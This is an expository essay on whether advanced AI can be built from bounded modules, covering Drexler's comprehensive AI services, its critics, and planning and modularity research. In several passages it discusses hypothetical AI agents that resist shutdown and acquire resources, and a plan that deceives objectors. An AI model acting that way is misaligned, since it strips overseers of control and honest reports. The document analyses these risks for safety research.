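# Can advanced AI be built from narrow, bounded modules? The question of task decomposability

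## Bounded services or one general agent: what the dispute is about

Task decomposability is the degree to which a complex task can be split into smaller tasks whose results combine into a result for the whole. It matters in AI safety because of a proposal to build very capable AI as a collection of many modules, each with a limited job. General ability would come from the collection rather than from a unified agent, meaning one general system that plans and carries out a whole open-ended task itself. The best-known version is "comprehensive AI services", which the engineer Eric Drexler described in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Supporters expect such a collection to be safer than a unified agent. Critics doubt that the tasks people most want done can be divided in the way the proposal requires.

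Suppose a company wants to develop a drug for a cancer that resists existing ones. If it uses a unified agent, it states that goal once. The agent reads the literature, picks a protein to target, designs molecules, orders laboratory tests and interprets the results. When a molecule proves toxic, the agent can redesign it, give up on the protein, or decide that patients this ill would accept the side effects. It uses what it has learned at each stage in the next, and continues for years until there is a drug or the company stops it.

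Now suppose the company uses modules. One takes a description of the disease and returns a ranked list of proteins. Another takes a single protein and returns candidate molecules. Another estimates toxicity, and others schedule experiments, analyse data and draft the application to the regulator. Each module receives an input, uses a fixed amount of computation, returns an output and stops. People, or another component called a coordinator, decide where each output goes and what happens next. The toxicity finding has to be passed back to the module that chose the protein, which may have kept no record of why it chose it.

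Drexler responds to an example from Nate Soares, who imagined a superintelligent system with the task of curing cancer and pointed out that the goal alone does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many tasks, including developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems, allocating money, reviewing rival proposals and treating patients. He finds it hard to imagine developers giving all of these to a generic system to learn as a single task. Laws and institutional rules already require human oversight of much of this work, so he considers oversight part of the job rather than an obstacle to it.

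### What bounds a service, and why that might make it safer

Drexler calls modules "services". He defines services as tasks performed to serve a client, and says developers typically optimise them to "deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The alignment researcher Rohin Shah, in a summary that shares the title of Drexler's report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), turned this typical feature into the definition. In his version, an AI system counts as a service only if its task has a limited result and it must produce that result within fixed limits on resources and time. The safety argument needs this stricter definition. Drexler's standard example is machine translation, where the task ends once the system has translated the passage it was given.

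These bounds limit the task a service performs but not what it knows. A first-rate translator needs some history, chemistry and psychology, and Drexler accepts that a translation service may know more of all three than any human does. Services may call on other services, and they may act in the physical world, as a self-driving car does. One service builds new services. Drexler calls the whole collection comprehensive because it can produce a new module when a new task arises.

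The safety argument starts from a standard worry about unified agents, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would find many of the same intermediate goals useful, including staying in operation, keeping their goals intact, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Even an agent with no ill will towards anyone will get further in running a ten-year drug programme if nobody switches it off and if it controls more laboratories.

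Drexler answers that such subgoals serve final goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future. They take effort now and help only later, so they are worth pursuing only if the task lasts long enough to benefit from them. A module that has an hour to estimate the toxicity of one molecule has no use for a second data centre, because the hour will be over before the data centre can help. It also gains nothing by resisting shutdown, since it was going to stop anyway.

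Drexler also argues that if developers optimise a system for a bounded task and penalise the computation it uses, they select against everything that does not help with the task, including unrelated planning. He compares this to the trade-off between speed and passenger capacity in racing cars and buses. Developers can also control what information each module receives, test it separately, freeze a version that works and have independent modules criticise one another's output. He thinks a single opaque agent offers much less opportunity for this.

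A narrow subject is not enough to make a task bounded. Drexler himself repeats a remark the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky made around 1990, that a system with the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could serve that goal by turning every resource it can reach into chess-playing machinery. Chess is a very narrow subject, but the goal doesn't limit the means the system can use. "Find the best possible drug" has the same defect. "Return twenty candidates by Friday on this much computing" does not, because it limits both time and computing.

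A harder problem is that bounding a module does not limit what its output does afterwards. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, raised this in the comments on Shah's summary. Dai asked why a planning service that finishes on time and within budget could not return a plan that cures cancer but also causes human extinction, and that includes deceiving anyone who might object. Shah agreed that the dangerous subgoals would then be in the plan instead of the planner. Shah thought they would be easier to find and fix there, but admitted not being able to say exactly why.

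Another commenter, Peter McCluskey, read Drexler as holding that "cure cancer" is too broad a goal to give to software, and that people should first break it into narrower subtasks. On a further reading, McCluskey thought that senior decision-makers might still have a strong planning service, with restricted access. If McCluskey's first reading is right, a good part of the safety comes from splitting the task.

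### The premises

Drexler does not lay the case out as a list, but it needs four things to be true, and he argues for each of them somewhere in the report:

1. Complex tasks split into subtasks whose results combine into a result for the whole.
2. A bounded module can do each of the subtasks.
3. Something that is itself bounded can divide the work and put the results back together.
4. The resulting system competes with a unified agent on quality, speed and cost.

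The conclusion is that people could have the benefits of very capable AI without building the kind of agent that worries Bostrom. It fails if any of the premises is false. If the drug programme cannot be divided into bounded tasks, somebody has to give all of it to one system, and that system is the unified agent. If it can be divided, but one of the tasks is deciding what to pursue over the next ten years and no bounded module can do that, an open-ended agent will end up doing it, and calling the agent a module makes it no safer. If all the specialist work is bounded but only a general planner with a long view can direct it, the company has built a unified agent with unusually good tools. And if the modular programme works but takes twice as long to produce a drug, a competitor will use the unified agent instead.

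The case for bounded services depends mostly on the premise that complex tasks can be split. How a task divides determines the size of its largest piece, and so whether a bounded module can handle it. It also determines how much the coordinator has to understand. The coordinator can mostly forward results between independent pieces, but when the pieces depend on one another, it must understand the whole problem to see, for example, that a toxicity finding should reopen the choice of protein. Finally, the division determines how much information must pass between modules, which is a large part of a modular system's overhead. Shah pointed out this dependence on decomposition by comparing Drexler's model with iterated amplification, a training proposal in which an AI system answers hard questions by repeatedly breaking them into subquestions until a basic model can answer each one. That scheme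 works only if problems decompose, and Shah understood Drexler to expect something similar across the whole field.

Even if a task divides neatly, a unified agent might still do it better. Drexler doubts this, partly because specialisation has large advantages and partly because a general agent would have to perform all the same functions internally. Treating those functions as a single unit, he argues, hides the complexity without removing it. Shah disagrees, and expects structured collections of services to arrive first, since they need less computing power, but well-integrated systems to gradually replace them as computing power, data and model size grow. Shah's reason is the record of end-to-end training, in which developers train a system on its final result and let it learn its own internal stages.

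### How the critics located the disagreement

Later in 2019 Ben Cottier and Shah mapped the hypotheses behind arguments about AI alignment. One, labelled "Modularity over integration?", concerns whether, for the same resources, a collection of modular AI systems with distinct interfaces is generally more competent than a single integrated system. An interface is the channel and format through which one module passes information to another. The question covers competence, not safety. Cottier and Shah regarded it as close to a trade-off between specialisation and generality. Modules gain from specialising, but sharing information adds overhead, and one module may not do quite what another needs. They also thought human economies were an ambiguous precedent. The reliance of these economies on specialists seems to favour modules, but it may only reflect the limited size of the human brain, a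 limit machines need not share.

By then, Dai and Shah had found a different sticking point, about timing. Drexler expects superintelligent services to exist before general agents do, and he proposes using the interval to build defences against any dangerous agent that comes later. Dai asked why there would be such an interval. Once a good planning service exists, what would stop someone from connecting it to a service that executes plans, connecting that to the internet, and having an agent the same day?

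Shah offered one argument for a delay. Existing training techniques produced systems that optimise over a bounded stretch of time, and nobody knew how to use them to get an agent that pursues goals over the very long term. Dai replied that nobody knew how to use them for many of the services either, and asked why this breakthrough should come last. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that it would, but could not fully explain why. Dai then asked whether this was an important crux that Drexler had failed to argue for convincingly. Shah agreed that it was important and said that the report did contain arguments for Drexler's position, but that they were not strong enough to oblige everyone to accept it. Dai went through the sections Shah recommended and found that most supported a weaker claim, that general agents will not come *earlier* than services.

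Making services easier to combine helps them compete with a unified agent, but it also makes it easier for someone to combine them into one. Drexler accepts much of this. He writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, that services would lower the barriers to building such agents, and that people will probably build them unless something actively prevents it. So even if all four premises hold, they establish only that people could do without general agents, not that they will.

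Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a dilemma about the services themselves. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that as modules get more powerful, it becomes harder to ensure that each one is safe, and as they get weaker, it becomes harder to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. In the drug programme, a module given a year and a large budget to "develop a treatment" is hardly constrained by its bounds. A module that predicts whether one molecule will bind to one protein raises little safety concern, but developing a drug takes far more than a collection of such predictions, and something else has to supply the judgement needed to get from them to a drug.

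Ngo supports the second half mainly by arguing that many complex tasks do not divide into separable subtasks. The example is writing the critique itself, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly all the time. Ngo objects to building a general AI from parts only when humans must specify, or at least understand, the parts' roles and connections, because systems that learn their own internal organisation tend to do better. And if any component that performs useful computation counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, and calling something a service gives no assurance that it is safe.

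Ngo grants that services will probably be able to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything. Ngo also grants that, if both kinds of superintelligence existed, the kind made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe. Ngo anticipates Drexler's reply that the coordinator could also consist of bounded services, and says the real disagreement would then be about how competitive that decomposition is.

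The dilemma is a claim about two tendencies, and it does not rule out a middle range in which modules are weak enough to check and still strong enough to be worth combining. This range is presumably wide for translating a manual, since the chapters hardly depend on one another. Whether it exists at all for a drug programme depends as much on the nature of drug programmes as on AI.

### Modules made of language models

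Drexler's report appeared just before the systems that now fill most of these roles. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next; further training enables it to follow instructions, write programs and use other software. Its context is the text it is given when it produces its next output, and it has no other information except what it learned in training. One participant in a 2023 discussion of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* illustrated this with GPT-4. If you ask it for a piece of code and paste the code into a new session, the new session contains the code but no record of how it was produced. A subagent is a separate run of a language model, with its own context, that is given a subtask by a coordinator, which is often another run of the same model.

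This changes what a module is. In the post that began the discussion, Matthew Barnett (2023) observed that the report had left out foundation models, the large general models that developers train once and then adapt to many uses. He had understood the report to describe a separate model for each task in the economy, trained from scratch. Such a model would be narrow in capability, because it could do only its own task. A subagent is narrow only in role, since the run that estimates toxicity could also draft the regulator's letter or plan the whole programme if somebody asked it to.

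Barnett and a critic disagreed about whose forecast this favours. The critic pointed out that all copies of GPT-4 share the same training and much the same values, and that the field had produced a few large models from a few laboratories, whereas Drexler had described a world of composable products. Barnett granted that GPT-4 was not very modular but said it was still a bounded service, since it did not plot with its other copies to reach long-term goals. In part, the critic was talking about the model and Barnett about how people use it. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler makes a claim about use when he writes that systems of many components have become dominant and that orchestrating them has become central.

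His own design for this setting, the open agency model, also divides labour by role. Some models propose plans, others help people choose among them, and others carry out bounded parts of the chosen plan, such as making reservations for a trip. According to Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Drexler claims that AI could transform the world without depending on agents, but not that agents are impossible. He also thinks many safety properties could come from the design of the system more than from the alignment of each component, on Cotton-Barratt's reading. Cotton-Barratt lists questions on which Drexler says little, including when people would want agents even if they had plenty of powerful services.

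The safety argument from boundedness can still hold when the models are general, since Drexler never required a translator to be ignorant of chemistry, but it has less support. A model that can only estimate toxicity stays within its task because it can do nothing else, whereas a general model in the same role is kept there by the subtask, context, tools and budget it receives. Those limits hold only if the subtask makes sense without the rest of the programme.

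## What makes a task separable

Economists, programmers and AI planners developed ways to describe how far something can be divided long before anyone proposed AI services. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon told a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had about 1,000 parts each.

### The two watchmakers

Tempus's watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down unfinished, for instance to answer the phone, and he has to rebuild it from individual parts. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. If he is interrupted, he loses only the work on his current subassembly.

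Suppose each man has a 1% chance of being interrupted each time he adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row undisturbed, which has a probability of 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Each failed attempt wastes about 100 parts' worth of work. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), but each attempt succeeds about nine times in ten, and a failure wastes only about five parts' worth.

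Simon compared Tempus and Hora by multiplying three ratios. Hora completes 111 times as many assemblies per watch, while Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. These ratios imply that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. This estimate understates Hora's time because it counts five parts' work for every attempt, although most of his attempts succeed and take ten. The exact expected totals per watch are about 2.3 million additions for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000.

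Without interruptions, Hora does slightly more work than Tempus, making 1,110 joins instead of 1,000. When interruptions occur, however, Hora's work grows roughly in proportion to the size of the watch, whereas every extra hundred parts multiplies Tempus's work by about 2.7. Hora has this advantage because his intermediate results survive an interruption. Specialisation plays no part, since he builds the whole watch alone. Checking for errors after each small step of a long task helps for much the same reason.

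Simon applied the idea to problem solving with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. The faulty safe is easy to open because turning one dial does not disturb the others, and because the burglar can hear that a dial is right before the rest are.

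Many subtasks are easy to state separately but very hard to judge separately, because no immediate signal, such as a click, shows whether the output was good. For example, a module can return a ranked list of proteins for a cancer drug to target, but the company may not learn whether the top protein was a good choice until patients have taken the drug, years later.

### Nearly decomposable systems

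In the watchmaker story, Simon assumes that a watch can have stable pieces. For systems in general, he compared how strongly parts interact within subsystems and across them. He called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions across subsystems are weak but not negligible.

His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. A table of the rates at which heat flows between cubicles has large numbers in blocks along the diagonal, one block for each room, and small numbers everywhere else. Here is such a table for two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each and invented rates:

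| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Each entry gives how many degrees per hour one cubicle gains from another for each degree of difference between them. Suppose the cubicles in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees, and those in room B at 20 and 10. After three hours, both cubicles in room A are at about 24.4 degrees and both in room B are at about 15.6. The temperature has evened out within each room, but most of the difference between the rooms remains. After four days, the whole building is close to 20 degrees.

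As Simon stated the general result, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behaviour.

So whether a system can be divided depends on how long you follow it. Someone who treated room A as sealed would predict a steady 25 degrees, which is wrong by about half a degree after three hours and about five degrees after four days. Similarly, a chemistry group and a toxicology group can ignore each other for a week with little harm. But over three years, each group's findings change what the other should be working on, so a plan that kept them apart throughout would go badly wrong.

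The second proposition supports the use of modules. Room B affects the average temperature of room A only through its own average, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building will behave once each room has settled. If a task is nearly decomposable in this sense, the coordinator can work from summaries and leave the details inside the modules.

But heat flows steadily and a little at a time, and information often doesn't. The toxicology group might have nothing to tell the chemists for a year and then find that blocking the chosen protein damages the heart. That one short message would make most of the chemists' work useless, yet a count of messages would make the programme look nearly decomposable. Separability depends on how much one part's result can change what another part should do, and a summary of that result is adequate only if it keeps the details that could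 cause such a change.

Simon acknowledged that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable. He still expected such systems to be common in nature, because complex systems with stable intermediate forms had time to evolve and others mostly did not. He also found near-decomposability in firms, where people deal mainly with their own department, and in economies, though he noted that consumption is strongly linked to most other sectors.

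Another explanation he offered is that complex systems without this structure may be common but too hard for people to notice or understand. The same doubt applies to tasks. Organisations have completed many large projects by dividing them up, but that record leaves out projects that nobody attempted because they could not be divided.

### Independent, sequential and mutual dependence

A coordinator needs to know both the strength and the direction of interactions between subtasks. A table can show the direction, with a row and a column for each subtask and a mark wherever the subtask in the row needs something from the subtask in the column. If the table has no marks, the subtasks are independent, like toxicity tests on twenty unrelated molecules. If some ordering of the subtasks puts all the marks on one side of the diagonal, they are sequential, and each needs only the results of earlier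 ones. For example, a clinical trial needs a finished molecule.

If the subtasks can't be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones, some of them depend on each other. In drug discovery, for example, the best protein to target depends on which molecules chemists can make, and the molecules worth making depend on the protein. James Thompson distinguished the same three cases in his 1967 classification of interdependence in organisations.

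A coordinator can run independent subtasks at the same time and sequential ones in order. Mutually dependent subtasks need either repeated exchanges between modules or a single module that does them together. *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings* (Koehler and Hoffmann, 2000) describes a planning program, ALPINE, that takes the second approach. ALPINE represents dependencies as arrows between goals and merges any goals that lie on a loop of arrows.

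This gives a rough estimate of how large the largest module has to be. In a drug programme, a toxicity finding can reopen the choice of protein, and a trial result can reopen the choice of both protein and molecule. If the company merged all the steps connected by such loops, one module would contain nearly the whole programme. To keep the modules small, the company has to let them exchange messages instead, which is practical if the messages are short and a few rounds settle these choices.

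### Subgoals that undo one another

AI planning research makes these distinctions more exact. A planning program receives a starting state, a list of permitted actions and a goal made up of several subgoals, and it searches for a sequence of actions that achieves all of them. Richard Korf analysed in 1987 how much work the program saves by taking the subgoals separately. *Merging Separately Generated Plans with Restricted Interactions* (Yang, Nau and Hendler, 1992) reports that when the subgoals are independent, this divides both the number of options at each step and the number of steps by the number of subgoals.

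A program that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences. If the goal consists of two independent subgoals, each with five relevant actions and five steps, each subgoal has 3,125 possible sequences, for a total of 6,250.

Even then, solving the subgoals separately may not give the best overall plan. Yang and colleagues give the example of a man who wants bread and milk. He lives a mile from a bakery and a mile from a dairy, and the shops are a mile and a half apart. Two separate plans take him four miles. Merging them into one trip saves half a mile.

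Merging cannot always recover the best plan, because the best plan for each subgoal may not be part of the best plan for both. Suppose a supermarket a mile and a quarter away sells both bread and milk. The round trip is only two and a half miles, but the bread module would choose the bakery and the milk module would choose the dairy. If each module reports only its best plan, the coordinator cannot consider the supermarket. Some pairs of plans cannot be merged at all, for instance when the last step of each has to come before the first step of the other.

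Subgoals can interact and still be solved in order. Richard Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, explains that a set of subgoals is serialisable if the program can achieve them in some order without ever undoing one it has already achieved. Unlike independent subgoals, serialisable subgoals don't guarantee a reduction in search. In practice they often reduce it a good deal, since the program can ignore any action that would undo earlier work.

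Early planning programs relied on something like this. STRIPS, as Tate (1975) describes it, tried to achieve its goals one at a time in the order given, and could reverse the order if that failed. The Sussman anomaly, a three-block puzzle named after the AI researcher Gerald Sussman, shows how such an approach can go wrong. Block C sits on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table. The program can move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Its two subgoals are to put A on B and B on C.

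| Move | Starting with "A on B" | Starting with "B on C" | Considering both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | B onto C (subgoal achieved) | C to the table |
| 2 | A onto B (subgoal achieved) | B to the table (subgoal undone) | B onto C |
| 3 | A to the table (subgoal undone) | C to the table | A onto B |
| 4 | B onto C | B onto C | |
| 5 | A onto B | A onto B | |

Starting with "A on B" always fails in this way, because B cannot move while A is on top of it. Starting with "B on C" fails only if the program puts B on C immediately. If it moves C to the table first, it can then put B on C and A on B without undoing anything. The subgoals therefore meet Korf's definition of serialisable, although Yang and colleagues cite the anomaly as the most famous case of subgoals that do not.

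They are not *trivially* serialisable, a stricter condition described in the lecture slides *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*. Two subgoals meet it if every partial plan for either one can be extended to a plan for both. Here the shortest plan for "B on C" leads to a dead end, and the plan that works begins with a move that contributes nothing to "B on C". A module designed only to put B on C would have no basis for choosing that move.

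Korf attributed the clash to the choice of subgoals. If you add a third subgoal, C on the table, and work from the bottom of the stack up, the clash disappears. The added subgoal is obvious from the finished stack but is not part of either original subgoal, so the coordinator has to see enough of the problem to supply it.

In other problems no obvious change of subgoals helps. Getting the last pieces of a Rubik's Cube into place means moving pieces that were already right, and Korf reported that every known solution method undoes earlier subgoals at least temporarily. To find out whether some measure of progress could guide a program instead, Korf computed the true distance to the solution from each of the 3,674,160 positions of the smaller cube, which has two pieces along each edge. The average was 8.76 moves. Korf then tried four plausible measures, including the number of pieces already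 in the right place. None of them could guide a search the way the clicks do in Simon's safe. The positions they picked out were not even one move closer to the solution than average, and positions that looked nearly solved were farther away than average.

Korf's remedy was to replace single moves with macro-operators, or macros. A macro is a fixed sequence of moves that may disturb finished pieces but puts them all back by the end, with one more piece in place. A program with a table of macros can solve the cube one subgoal at a time, using one macro for each subgoal. The solutions can be longer than necessary, in the worst case by a factor equal to the number of subgoals, but for the full-sized cube they were about as long as an average human solver's, or shorter.

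This result should make critics of decomposition cautious. A task that looks inseparable in terms of its elementary actions may become separable once somebody finds the right larger units. But Korf's learning program found these units by searching the cube as a whole, which took about as long as solving a single scrambled cube without macros. That search is worthwhile if there are thousands of cubes to solve. A company developing one new drug would benefit much less from such a search, except where the project resembles earlier ones.

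### Dividing a task "in principle"

Every task a computer can do is divisible in principle, because the computer does it one instruction at a time. But this kind of division does not help the case for modules. Each instruction acts on the state left by all the earlier ones, and one cannot tell from a single instruction whether it brings the task closer to completion.

Korf had to exclude similar cases to make the claim about Rubik's Cube precise. A goal whose only subgoal is itself is serialisable by definition. So is the series of subgoals "get one move closer to the solution", since a program that achieves each of these never has to go back. But nobody can tell whether a move has brought the cube closer without an exhaustive search or a table of every position, so all the difficulty of the original problem now lies in recognising that a subgoal is complete.

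The drug company could divide its work this way by starting a new subagent every morning, giving it the complete record of the programme, and telling it to do one day's work towards a cure and update the record. Each run has a fixed budget and stops in the evening, so it meets the time and resource limits of Drexler's services. But each run also has to understand the whole programme and decide what to do next, and the record carries the long-term goal from day to day, so the company would have built a unified agent that works in daily instalments.

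Dividing a task supports the argument for bounded services only if each part needs much less than the whole state and someone can judge a part's result without first completing everything else. Both conditions are matters of degree. A subagent that needs a two-page summary of the programme meets the first condition better than one that needs all the laboratory notes, even if the second can read them in a minute.

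Theoretical results support the claim that tasks are divisible in principle, but also show how little this guarantees. They concern PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* (Bylander, 1992) proves that every solvable instance of such a problem can be converted into one that is serially decomposable, the property on which Korf's macro method depends. It also proves that deciding whether a given problem already has this property is as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

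Koehler and Hoffmann reached a similar result for the seemingly simple question of which of two subgoals to achieve first. In general, answering it exactly is at least as hard as solving the original planning problem. These results concern the worst case, and many real tasks have structure that people can easily see. But the results show that a coordinator cannot always find a good division with little computation and leave the difficult work to the modules.

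### Choosing where to cut

Koehler and Hoffmann responded by settling for quick approximations, which had both benefits and drawbacks in their experiments. One test problem was replacing flat tyres. Their method sorted the goals into ordered groups, so the planner first inflated all the spare wheels, then mounted them, then tightened the nuts, and finally put the tools away. On its own, the planner took 17 seconds for two tyres and could not solve the problem for three. With the groups, a filter that discarded irrelevant actions, and a rule to handle the goals in each group one at a time, it solved the problem for ten tyres in 17 seconds.

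The plans became slightly wasteful, growing from 30 actions to 34 for two tyres. After mounting a wheel, the planner lowered the hub so that it could replace the next wheel, and later had to jack the hub up again to do up the nuts. These extra actions result directly from where the method divided the task, and they are a minor drawback given that the problem was previously out of reach.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, the method found what looks like the ideal division, with the largest disc first and then each smaller one. With this division, the same planner took 2,340 seconds to solve the seven-disc puzzle instead of 69, although it produced the same plan. Koehler and Hoffmann could not explain the slowdown. A different planner was faster with the same division, solving the three-disc puzzle in a quarter of a second instead of eight seconds.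 How well a division works therefore depends partly on the module that solves the pieces, and results with one kind of module may not apply to another.

David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) showed how much it matters where a program is divided. The paper divides a small indexing program in two ways. The program takes lines of text, produces every version of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the versions in alphabetical order.

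The first division follows the order of processing. One module reads the lines into memory, the next produces the shifted versions, another sorts them, and another prints them, while a control module runs the others in turn. Parnas reported that most programmers would divide the work roughly like this. In the second division, each module hides one design decision from the others. For instance, only the storage module contains the details of how the program stores the text, and other modules call it to get a particular character in a particular word.

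Both divisions work, and Parnas pointed out that the finished programs could be identical when they run. They differ in how much code has to change when the programmers change a design decision. If they decide to store the text differently, they have to alter every module in the first version but only the storage module in the second. If they decide to sort entries as needed instead of all at once, the first version's printing module stops working because it requires a complete sorted list, while in the second version only the sorting module has to change.

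Parnas concluded that it is almost always a mistake to start dividing a program from a flowchart of its steps. He proposed that designers instead list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and hide each one inside a module. A straightforward implementation of this design runs more slowly than one based on the flowchart because it switches between modules far more often. The evidence is also limited, since a good programmer could write the whole example program in a week or two, and Parnas described his judgment that his design is easier to understand as subjective. Still, the example shows that heavy dependence between modules can come from the division and not from the task.

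A drug programme with one module for proteins, one for molecules and one for toxicity is divided by the steps of a flowchart. Under Parnas's approach, one module might instead hold the choice of protein, along with the reasons for it, the alternatives and all the evidence against it. It would then be clear where to send a toxicity finding, and the module that received it would have the information needed to reconsider the choice.

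Some dependence would remain however the task was divided. If the protein changes, the chemists have to start again, because their molecules were designed to fit the old one. Parnas's method also requires designers to predict which decisions are likely to change. Programmers who have built a few indexing programs can do that fairly well. It is harder in research on a new disease, where a large part of the work is finding out which early decisions were wrong.

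## Why specialists might be enough

Companies develop drugs for new diseases by dividing the work among specialists, even though late findings keep overturning early decisions. Drexler bases his positive case on facts like this. He argues that organisations already have abilities far beyond any individual's, and that they get them by giving people different tasks and different knowledge.

### Divided knowledge and the space of tasks

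Drexler's examples of separate fields are organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations. Different people can learn these at the same time in different places, because a student of chemistry needs almost nothing from a student of finance. The fields also remain largely separate at work. A company that runs a chemical plant needs all four, but specialists in each field use most of its information only among themselves, and the plant's managers work with a small part of it. In Simon's terms, Drexler is claiming that knowledge is nearly decomposable. He expects machines to benefit from this as people do, since developers can train separate systems for loosely connected subjects in parallel.

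These four fields overlap little, which makes them a favourable example. Medicinal chemistry and toxicology overlap a good deal, and a drug programme can fail because of a problem that involves both. Even when people can study a project's fields separately, they may have to make some of its decisions together, such as the choice of protein and the choice of molecule. The way knowledge divides into fields therefore supports the case for specialised training more directly than the case for specialised work.

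Drexler also cites a 2017 translation system in which Google researchers combined thousands of small, identical networks, called experts, with a component that sends each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. During training, the experts came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning without being assigned them. The design let a model be up to a thousand times larger with little loss of efficiency. This is good evidence that specialisation helps, even within a single model. But one training process shaped all the experts together, and their specialities were too peculiar for a person to have thought of them as separate jobs. The example therefore also fits Ngo's view that learned divisions of labour do better than designed ones.

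Drexler explains how many specialists could add up to general ability by picturing all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service has a tile that covers the tasks it can do. A service that translates only French has a small tile, and a general translator has a larger one. Requests that fall in the gaps between tiles, where no existing service can do the task, go to a service that builds new services. That service has a very large tile, but the first customer for something new has to wait and pay while it gathers data and trains it. It is backed up by still broader and slower research systems, which look for new designs and training methods.

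Drexler thinks the picture could also become a working mechanism. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, and similar items have similar lists. If tasks and services had such lists too, a system could choose the service whose list best matched the task's. He cites a search method, used by the retailer Alibaba to recommend products, that finds the hundred nearest items among more than ten million within milliseconds. Training could adjust the lists until closeness predicted how well a service would do a task.

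All this helps find a module once somebody has stated the task, but somebody still has to break a goal like "cure this cancer" into requests that are each narrow enough for one module to handle.

Drexler's most detailed example of such a division is engineering design. One component talks with the client about what they want, and another turns the conversation into technical specifications. Others propose designs, simulate them and score them against the specifications, repeating this until some score well. A shared library keeps new designs for later use. Further components screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones, and experience with the products informs the next round. Drexler points out that human engineers organise their work in the same general way. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world.

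This division works well when a simulator can score a design before anyone builds it, which gives engineers something like the clicks of Simon's faulty safe. Simulations of the human body are much less reliable, so a drug programme has to do part of its testing in clinical trials, and one round of proposing and testing can take years.

### What a training budget buys

In a later essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler adds an argument based on the cost of training. A language model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Developers get the best results by increasing both in proportion, so the cost of training grows with the square of the model's size. A model with ten times the parameters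 needs ten times the text and a hundred times the computing.

Training one model with 500 billion parameters costs as much as training 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each, because a model a tenth the size costs a hundredth as much to train. Together, the 100 models have ten times as many parameters as the single large model, and the 10,000 have a hundred times as many. Each small model is also cheaper to run than the large one, by a factor of about ten at 50 billion parameters and about a hundred at 5 billion.

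The calculation assumes there is enough specialist text to train all the models. Each 50-billion-parameter model trains on a tenth as much text as the large model, so a hundred of them need ten times as much in total. The 10,000 smallest models need a hundred times as much. If that much specialist text doesn't exist, the models have to share training text, and much of the extra capacity stores the same information more than once.

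Ngo raised a related problem in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, well before this essay. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If AI services also need similar faculties, Ngo argued, merging the services into a single system would probably be more efficient. Separately trained specialists in toxicity and chemistry would each have to learn to read English, do arithmetic and follow an argument, while a single large model learns these skills once.

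How much this matters depends on the size of the common core. Suppose every competent model needs a core of *c* billion parameters, and only the rest can hold specialist knowledge. If each specialist has *s* billion parameters, the budget allows (500/*s*)² of them, each with *s* − *c* billion left for specialist knowledge. Their combined specialist capacity is greatest when *s* is twice *c*. The table shows the results, with sizes in billions of parameters.

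| Common core | Best size of specialist | Number of specialists | Their combined specialist capacity | Specialist capacity of the large model | Advantage of specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | 10,000 | 25,000 | 497.5 | 50 times |
| 25 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 | 475 | 5.3 times |
| 50 | 100 | 25 | 1,250 | 450 | 2.8 times |
| 125 | 250 | 4 | 500 | 375 | 1.3 times |
| 250 | 500 | 1 | 250 | 250 | none |

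A core of 25 billion parameters would not fit in the 5-billion-parameter specialists, which rules them out. It would also cut the advantage of the 50-billion-parameter specialists roughly in half. If the core takes up half of the large model, no advantage is left.

But developers can train the core once and copy it. Suppose they train a core with 25 billion parameters and then extend each copy to 50 billion, using extra text in proportion to the parameters they add. Each extension takes half as much compute as training a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch, so the compute budget is enough for the core and 199 specialists. Their combined specialist capacity is about ten times that of the large model, which restores nearly all of the original advantage.

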